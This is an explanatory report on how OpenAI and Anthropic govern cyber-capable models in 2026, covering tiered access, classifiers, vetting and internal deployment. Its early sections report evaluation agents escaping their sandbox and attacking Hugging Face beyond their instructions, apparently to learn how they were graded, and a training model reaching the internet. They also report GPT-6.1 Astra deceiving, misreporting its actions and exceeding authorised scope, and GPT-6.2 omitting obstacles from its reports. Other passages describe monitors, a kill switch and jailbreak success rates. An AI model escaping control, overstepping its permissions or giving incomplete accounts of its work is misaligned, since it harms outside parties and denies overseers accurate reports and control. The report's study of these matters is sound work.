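OpenAI adopted many of these measures after an incident in July 2026. It had reduced safeguards for internal cybersecurity evaluations so that it could measure everything its models could do. The models escaped their isolated environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models had no instructions to target Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, write that the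 agents broke in to find out how the evaluation was grading them.

No customer took part in any of this, so stricter customer tiers would not have prevented it. OpenAI concluded that it could not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It was also rewriting its safety rules, which it admitted were out of date, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

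The new arrangements partly failed on 20 September, when a research model in training got limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, and staff were unsure whether they should stop it. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

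OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. When training resumed on 1 October, the models had no internet access. The company also built Control Room, so that stopping a task no longer depends on the task's own software. Each research task has an identifier, and the system that runs the model must get permission from Control Room before producing output. Once someone stops a task, Control Room rejects its further requests. Output ends within 35 seconds rather than immediately, because the system stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. The Insider reported that, for frontier research, a Control Room failure blocks all requests until it is working again. If monitoring now detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

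OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitors knowing what had happened in July. The monitors also did well in September, which was a fairer test because the incident was new. The weak point was the response to the alert, and Control Room speeds up that response only after a person or a monitor has decided to intervene.

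The pauses were voluntary, and OpenAI said that it had lost ground to competitors because of the one in September. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that OpenAI has since argued for common industry standards, so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, by six weeks for new frontier models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that Anthropic told TechCrunch it had made this decision independently of any security incidents.

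### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor, and in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task users had authorised without checking with them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

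Here the review before external deployment worked as OpenAI intended. It stopped a flagship product shortly before launch because of the model's own conduct, which vetting customers could not have corrected. Even a trustworthy user who gives an agent access to company files needs it to stay within its instructions and report honestly. OpenAI stopped only that model and still sold the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that the next version of Sol kept the same prices.

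GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. Between the two models, OpenAI had cut its training systems off from the internet, put Control Room into service and extended its monitoring. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reported that it had also tightened the filters on dangerous requests. The alignment tests for GPT-6.2 covered the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra. They checked whether agents got around explicit refusals, exceeded their permissions or concealed obstacles from users. Other tests checked whether an agent would carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

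GPT-6.2 passed the review but still tends to leave out obstacles when it reports on its work, a fault that closely resembles one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem small enough to accept, or thought its other safeguards made up for it. Bloomberg (2026) noted that the release came just days before Anthropic's stock market debut, and that the two companies compete fiercely for business customers. The timing doesn't establish OpenAI's motives, but it shows that the company runs its own review under commercial pressure.

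### Which rules apply to internal deployment

The case for treating internal use as a separate regulatory problem predates these incidents. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues) argued that companies would first use their most advanced systems internally, where governance appeared to be absent. Some systems might never be released. AI researchers are AI companies' scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company that can automate research gains a lead that it can use to get further ahead. It then has a reason to keep its best model for itself.

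Inside the company, such a system might have more permissions and fewer safeguards than the version customers use. It might also do more sensitive work, including research on its own successors. Stix and colleagues most feared two outcomes. A model that secretly pursues its own goals could help build or check later models, and gain access and resources without anyone noticing. Or a company could use rapid internal progress to accumulate power unnoticed, to the point where it disrupts democratic institutions.

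Existing law could already apply to some internal use of AI. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, a regulator or court could read "deploy" to mean more than public or commercial release, but this depended on interpretation. Some definitions expressly included internal use. Rules for other dangerous products, such as biological agents, new chemicals and pesticides, are often clearer. They commonly require organisations to evaluate the risks and limit who has access internally.

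In 2025 the argument rested mainly on forecasts, and Stix and colleagues acknowledged how little anyone outside the companies knew about internal deployment. The Hugging Face incident supports part of the argument, because a developer lost control of models that no customer had used and an outside company suffered the consequences. The incident is weaker evidence for secret, long-term scheming, since the agents were attacking during a test of their attack skills and appear to have been seeking information about their grading.

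Stix and colleagues recommended that companies test for scheming before internal use, give staff different levels of access according to need, and set up bodies to oversee internal deployment. They also wanted companies to tell governments about internal systems and work with governments on emergency plans. OpenAI has since adopted some of these recommendations. It treats internal deployment as a separate stage, monitors every internal deployment in which a model uses tools, and discusses internal deployment in its system cards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required adequate safeguards before deployment for models rated High, and also during development for models rated Critical. OpenAI's strongest models are now rated Critical in cybersecurity.

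In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices meet new legal requirements, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. The Californian act, as passed in September 2025, requires large developers to send a state office regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. Developers do not need the state's permission to use a model internally.

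California has since sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit means a court may have to consider what a developer owes the public before it releases anything.

### Outside evaluators with access to internal systems

Unlike most outside testers, embedded evaluators work inside the company and see some of what its staff see, including unreleased models and training records. They need enough time to examine this material, as the investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit first had two days at OpenAI's offices, then were invited back twice, for six days in total. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports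 that there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or incomplete.

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Anthropic is developing three levels of access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. At the first level, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may require redactions, which they can challenge in public. At the third, they have similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

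METR is at the third level. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction as long as it does not reveal the withheld information.

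SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is at the first level, so Anthropic can stop it from publishing. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Some of the information that companies most want to protect is also relevant to judging a model's risks.

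OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November and announced them in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The table draws on the terms that thezvi collected.

| Organisation | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
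| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a broader study of monitoring still awaits agreement |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that stay internal; a longer follow-up planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

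Apollo Research, which published the 2025 report on internal deployment, can now examine it at first hand at OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

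Critics say these terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This may make staff reluctant to raise problems they know about.

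Three former OpenAI safety researchers also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They know how such access works in practice because they worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. They are not neutral, since OpenAI had recently dismissed them, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. But one of their complaints is easy to check against the published terms. Mikita Balesni recalled evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had already promised access like an employee's.

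Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI approves many of the assessors' team members and has the final say over much of what they can investigate. Anthropic also chooses its own evaluators, so this part of the criticism applies to it too.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. These points are a fair defence of a pilot, and thezvi welcomes the four projects as useful work that OpenAI commissioned voluntarily. The projects could reveal much about whether OpenAI's models are aligned and whether its tests would detect a problem. But none of them is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. In September its monitoring system worked, but the people who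 had to act on the alert did not know whether to stop the run.

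## One model with different safeguards for different users

A developer that has cleared a model for release can run the same weights behind several sets of safeguards and sell each combination as a product for different users. Anthropic gives the combinations different names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos. OpenAI usually keeps one name, such as GPT-6 Astra, and varies how often the model refuses depending on what the customer is approved to do. Both companies also package their models as finished security tools.

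### What happens to a request

Suppose a programmer asks a hosted model to write an exploit for a flaw in a web server. The developer's system first checks the account to see which organisation the programmer belongs to, whether that organisation is approved for fewer restrictions, and whether the programmer has chosen to use that approval for this request. These checks determine which safeguards apply.

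Classifiers then read the request. Anthropic says those on Fable also look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Activations may reveal a harmful purpose that careful wording hides.

Even if no classifier flags a request, the model may refuse it because its developer trained it to. A developer can easily switch off a classifier for one account and leave it on for another, but trained refusals are part of the weights that all customers share. These refusals can still vary somewhat between accounts. For example, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of security requests from accounts it considers high-risk.

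Developers handle blocked requests differently. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may stop the work, and if an account shows enough signs of suspicious activity, it may temporarily limit access while it investigates. Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model, a technique known as fallback, and says it tells the user when this happens.

OpenAI also checks GPT-6 Astra while it works, using classifiers that follow the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while in the API the task stops. OpenAI warns that these checks can interrupt long jobs that have no obvious connection with security. The checks guard against the model's own mistakes and misbehaviour, so trusting a customer is not a reason to remove them.

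### Fable and Mythos

Fable and Mythos have the same weights and, in version 5.2, cost the same per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable's safeguards let the company offer it to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable has classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and since its launch in June it has also had one for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

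The cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block not only exploits but also the other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to the next. In Anthropic's tests, they kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of attack tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to get around the classifiers.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow range of weapons-related biology requests. For Fable 5, it widened the block to most biology and chemistry, partly because of an experiment with adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Mythos-class models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models on unpublished data from the company Dyno Therapeutics, without specific training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.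 Anthropic conceded that the block was too broad and said it had accepted this to release Fable sooner.

Fable 5.2 still blocks exploit writing, penetration testing (attacks by a security team to find a system's weaknesses) and most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reported that blocked biology requests now go to the newer Claude Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Claude Opus 4.8.

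Mythos keeps some safeguards too. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes it as more permissive, primarily in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic can also lift restrictions in one field at a time. In June it removed the cybersecurity safeguards for its Glasswing partners and planned a separate programme for biologists, which would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones. Biologists don't need help with exploits, so keeping the cybersecurity safeguards hardly limits them and gives a dishonest applicant less to gain.

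Fallback makes false alarms less harmful because someone with an innocent question about a virus gets an answer from a capable model instead of a refusal. But an attacker also gets an answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable passes to it. Anthropic's test with the attack tasks could not confirm this, because the company ran it with fallback switched off, so blocked requests got no answer.

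Some evidence suggests that the fallback model is the weaker point. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a blog post about version 5.1, paddo (2026) writes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. If that reading of the results is right, the classifiers kept the attackers away from Fable and limited the harm they could do to what an older model made possible. A developer that uses fallback therefore needs to know how dangerous both models are.

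Fallback also makes it harder for customers to know what they are buying. In July, according to paddo, users complained that Fable 5 had become less intelligent. An outside benchmarking group found that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic later published scores for both versions of the 5.1 model on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos because of the cybersecurity safeguards, although paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

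For version 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of scientific work. Since the tests differ, the smaller gap does not prove that the safeguards now reduce performance less. Some published scores also exclude tasks that used a fallback model. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) noted that Fable 5.2's leaderboard result on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, excludes nine such tasks. A customer with similar tasks would get the weaker model's answers.

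### Standard, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August 2026 OpenAI divided its Daybreak programme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red is for advanced work, including authorised attacks on a customer's own systems. Everyone else gets standard safeguards. According to The Indian Express, GPT-6 Astra with these safeguards will review code for security flaws but refuse to write a proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attack works.

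What Blue and Red approval are worth depends on the model. The table follows the one on OpenAI's help page for Daybreak.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
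| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, after separate approval |

The exception is an employee whose organisation has Red approval but gives them only Blue access. That employee can still get reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the two GPT-6.1 models, but gets the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2.

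Blue approval has therefore become less valuable as the models have improved. In August it gave defenders fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. On 1 September OpenAI said it would extend GPT-6 Astra's advanced security functions to Blue after a trial with a small group. By the time it released GPT-6.2 in November, OpenAI had extended them only to Blue users inside organisations that also had Red approval.

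Reduced refusals are off by default, even after approval. An administrator must enable them for particular employees or software projects. In the Codex app, the user then has to turn on a Daybreak switch before sending a request. A program that uses the API must specify the access level in the request. An approved security team therefore does most of its ordinary work under standard safeguards, unless it chooses otherwise. The default also makes a company less likely to accidentally expose reduced refusals through a chatbot for its customers, which OpenAI prohibits.

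OpenAI keeps some safeguards in place for approved users. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, trusted access applies only to the approved field and use, and OpenAI still monitors that access and restricts the most dangerous kinds of help.

### The specially trained Cyber models

OpenAI gives the Cyber models further training for security work, so their weights differ from those of the general models. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol further to make GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is meant to find unknown flaws, combine several into one attack, and refuse less often. Red customers must select a Cyber model by name to use one. Requesting Red access on GPT-6.2 Astra only makes that model refuse less often.

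OpenAI compared the options on a set of sensitive requests, such as getting past a login or turning an ordinary user's access into full control. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* reported the share that each option completed:

| Model and access | Sensitive requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
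| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 95% |

Blue made almost no difference on these requests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*, Blue removes the safeguards that screen requests before the model answers them. It does not undo the model's training, and GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses many requests that could help an attacker as well as a defender. Developers can therefore loosen a filter without making a model much more willing to help with attacks. The set contains few of the routine tasks OpenAI designed Blue for, so the results do not show how much Blue helps with those.

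Special training also makes the model more skilled. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including those that Astra did not refuse. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a given flaw on a remote target, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, compared with 32.1% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's researchers have used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox and to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel.

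Anthropic's approach is easier to undo than OpenAI's, because its vetted customers use the same weights as everyone else and the company can restore the missing classifiers immediately. OpenAI trains its Cyber models to be permissive, but still surrounds them with checks that block high-risk help and detect work outside the user's authorisation. It also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber would exploit a tempting service outside the scope of its task. The model left the service alone in 99.93% of tests without special safety instructions and in all tests with them.

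### Restricted models inside finished products

An organisation that wants its code checked may not need a model that will also attack systems on request. Anthropic sells such customers Claude Security, a product running on Mythos 5.2 that scans code for vulnerabilities, watches for new ones as the code changes and tracks whether they get fixed. Customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme required for direct access to the model.

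With direct access, a customer decides what to ask Mythos for and can keep rephrasing a request that the model refuses. With a scanning product, the customer only submits code, and the product carries out a task that Anthropic designed and returns a list of problems to fix. This leaves fewer openings for a jailbreak and makes it harder to turn the model against a live system. However, much of the code that companies depend on is public, so a dishonest customer could submit software that other people run and get a list of unrepaired flaws that would be valuable to an attacker.

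OpenAI's closest equivalent is the Daybreak plugin for Codex. One part, Daybreak Defense Factory, continuously scans code, investigates what it finds and prepares repairs for people to review. Another, Daybreak Red Team, supports authorised tests of a customer's defences. Customers who want to use Daybreak outside the plugin need Blue or Red approval. OpenAI's help page does not name the plugin's underlying model, so it is unclear whether the plugin, like Claude Security, gives customers indirect access to a model they could not otherwise use.

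OpenAI bars approved customers from reselling Daybreak access or building it into software for outsiders, and directs companies that want to do so to a separate partner programme. Without this rule, one approved company could give a model that refuses fewer requests to thousands of people whom OpenAI had never checked.

### How well the safeguards work

OpenAI tested its models with a collection of jailbreaks that it chose, all aimed at security requests. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of them, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that Astra still complied with 8.5%. OpenAI presents the result as evidence that it trained the model better, so the separate classifiers may stop some of the requests that Astra would have answered.

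A refusal rate for single requests also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried 20 would succeed at least once about 83% of the time:

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that resists one trick often resists similar ones. But the calculation shows why OpenAI now monitors more of what high-risk users do and treats their accounts more strictly.

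Anthropic commissioned outside tests of Fable 5. One unnamed partner found that the model did not comply with any standalone harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits or evading defences, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. An external bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak (one that works on a wide range of requests) in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

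Despite these results, a jailbreak technique later in June prompted the US export controls that forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. When the model returned in July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique "in over 99% of cases", according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That figure shows that the classifier works against a known technique, but since Fable was jailbroken after earlier good test results, it may reveal little about how well the classifier would block a new one.

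A safeguard must stop attackers while letting legitimate work through. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across frontier models when OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Hugging Face's responders had been unable to use frontier models during the July incident. They had no comparable help against the OpenAI agents that were attacking the company with their safeguards reduced.

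Anthropic reported in June that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In early testing of Fable 5.2 across its chatbot, Claude Code and Cowork, it recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Fewer blocks could mean that the classifiers make fewer mistakes or that they let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would make the drop a real improvement, but it measured both the blocks and the robustness itself.

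OpenAI similarly says in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. That claim covers many kinds of requests, but for security work OpenAI expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

### Why vetting allows a looser filter

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly blocks. Because malicious requests are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can affect many people. Take an invented service that receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It stops 95 malicious requests and misses 5. It also blocks about 50,000 harmless ones:

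0.005 × 9,999,900 ≈ 50,000

Fewer than one in 500 blocked requests is malicious. The classifier is accurate by most standards, but harmless requests outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so it blocks far more harmless requests than malicious ones even though it rarely makes mistakes.

The developer could make the classifier less sensitive for everyone. Suppose it then caught 80% of malicious requests and wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless ones. It would block only about 10,000 harmless requests a day but miss 20 malicious ones instead of 5. If a missed request could help shut down a hospital's computers, the developer might reasonably keep the stricter setting and accept the complaints.

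Vetting offers a better trade-off because some users get more false alarms than others. Suppose that security professionals send 100,000 of the 10 million requests. Their work looks like an attack, so the classifier wrongly flags 20% of their requests, which accounts for 20,000 of the 50,000 false alarms. Suppose also that vetting keeps out nearly all attackers, so only one of the 100 malicious requests comes from this group. If the developer switches off the classifier for vetted professionals, it removes 20,000 false alarms and lets through at most one more malicious request. Switching it off for everyone would remove all 50,000 false alarms but let through 95 more malicious requests.

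The benefit depends on how well users are vetted. An attacker who steals a vetted professional's password also gets the looser settings, so a vetted account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. Requests from a vetted account may also do more damage, especially if the account has access to a Cyber model. This is one reason to keep some safeguards for everyone and to turn on reduced refusals only when a user needs them.

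OpenAI applied a stricter filter to GPT-6.2, even for some vetted users. Infobae reported that both GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what they would refuse. The stricter defaults hamper some legitimate security work, and a defender with only Blue approval cannot avoid them on GPT-6.2. To get fewer refusals, that defender has to use an older model such as GPT-6 Sol or work for an organisation that OpenAI has approved for Red.

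## How users are vetted for the less restricted tiers

Applicants for reduced refusals have to show who they are, what security work they do and how well they protect their accounts. In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about how many people to admit, but their programmes have since become more alike. Both accept individuals for routine defensive work and reserve help with attacking systems almost entirely for organisations.

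### Forty organisations or thousands of individuals

OpenAI began vetting security professionals on 5 February 2026 with a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that safeguards had hindered honest work because attackers and defenders make the same requests. Individuals could get fewer refusals by passing an automated identity check, and OpenAI gave a few organisations more permissive models.

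In April, a week after Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations, OpenAI defended its own plan to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios.

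The two policies were less different than they look from the numbers. Everyone in OpenAI's programme got fewer refusals on existing models, while Anthropic's partners got a stronger model that nobody could buy. OpenAI also started with a small group when it released its most permissive version, GPT-5.4-Cyber. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people at Anthropic's 40 partner organisations probably had access.

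Anthropic then extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries, which would bring the total to roughly 190. Anthropic lists this expansion before the June launch of Mythos 5. By July it was also running a Cyber Verification Program, under which its weaker Opus and Sonnet models blocked fewer requests from approved professionals.

In October, Anthropic divided that programme into three tiers and added Mythos 5.1. According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Glasswing members would move into the top tier without new approval for current models. Organisations that Anthropic had not invited could now apply to use a Mythos model.

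From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on stronger account protection, according to its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). When the programme became part of Daybreak, OpenAI let only organisations apply for the Red tier.

Biologists have had to wait longer. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards still made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and promised to fix this by offering vetted access. Its Life Sciences Verification Program was invitation-only in September, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. By late November, Anthropic was inviting researchers to apply.

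### An application from start to approval

A small company that tests its clients' security by attacking their systems, and wants Claude's help, needs Red Team Access, the middle tier of Anthropic's programme. The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what the company must do.

An administrator uses an enterprise or API account to apply for the whole company. They show a passport or other government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. They give the company's legal name, address and registration number, and describe what the team does and how it will use Claude.

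The company must then prove that it does this kind of work. It can show a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known software vulnerabilities, for discovering a flaw. Membership of a recognised association of security teams or an accreditation for security testing would also do. A company with none of these can still qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, advertises its testing services and has two certified testers. It must also supply a client reference, redacted contract or redacted test report from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

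Next, the company attests to its security. Its staff must use company accounts on devices the company controls, and it must run background checks and restrict outgoing network traffic. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. If the company qualifies for the lowest tier, Defense Access, it gets that tier while it waits.

Approval lets a company use Claude only on its own code, products and infrastructure, so a business that tests clients' systems needs a second approval. It must explain how its service works and name an officer responsible for it. Its own staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may never send prompts or see the raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week.

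Large companies with their own attack teams go through different checks. They can show they have a serious security programme with, for example, a current security certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. They name the team and its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

OpenAI publishes less detail about what counts as evidence. It may ask about an organisation's cybersecurity capabilities, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI then weighs identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. Applicants must agree to test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test.

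The table compares the tiers that security professionals can apply for.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the applicant must show | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations on paid plans | Identity, a description of the work and basic account security | No default limit on users; decision target of two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | A record of security testing and stricter security controls | Up to 75 users |
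| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access does not meet | Up to 25 users; the US government takes part in the review |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Information about identity and intended use | Internal use only |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Businesses, although a few individuals have access as an exception | Information about the organisation, its capabilities and its intended use | Internal use by default; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

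### Tying approval to accounts and networks

Vetting is of little use if an approved customer's access can easily spread to other people, so OpenAI and Anthropic tie each approval to particular accounts. OpenAI's customers must use the organisation, workspace and API project named in their approval. Anthropic's approvals apply only to the workspaces that an administrator selects, according to its *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. The default workspace is not eligible, so a company is less likely to give everyone access by accident.

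Anthropic also limits who can be in those workspaces. For its two higher tiers, administrators can add only members of the team named in the application, and every administrator counts towards the limit on the number of people. If a company with Red Team Access adds a 76th person, all of its workspaces lose the reduced safeguards until it removes someone.

Other conditions make stolen credentials less useful. Software usually identifies itself to a hosted model with an API key, a secret string that works for anyone who copies it. In Anthropic's developer console, Defense Access requires keys that expire within seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it allows none. The two higher tiers already require customers to turn off API keys. Anthropic recommends that customers' software use temporary credentials instead.

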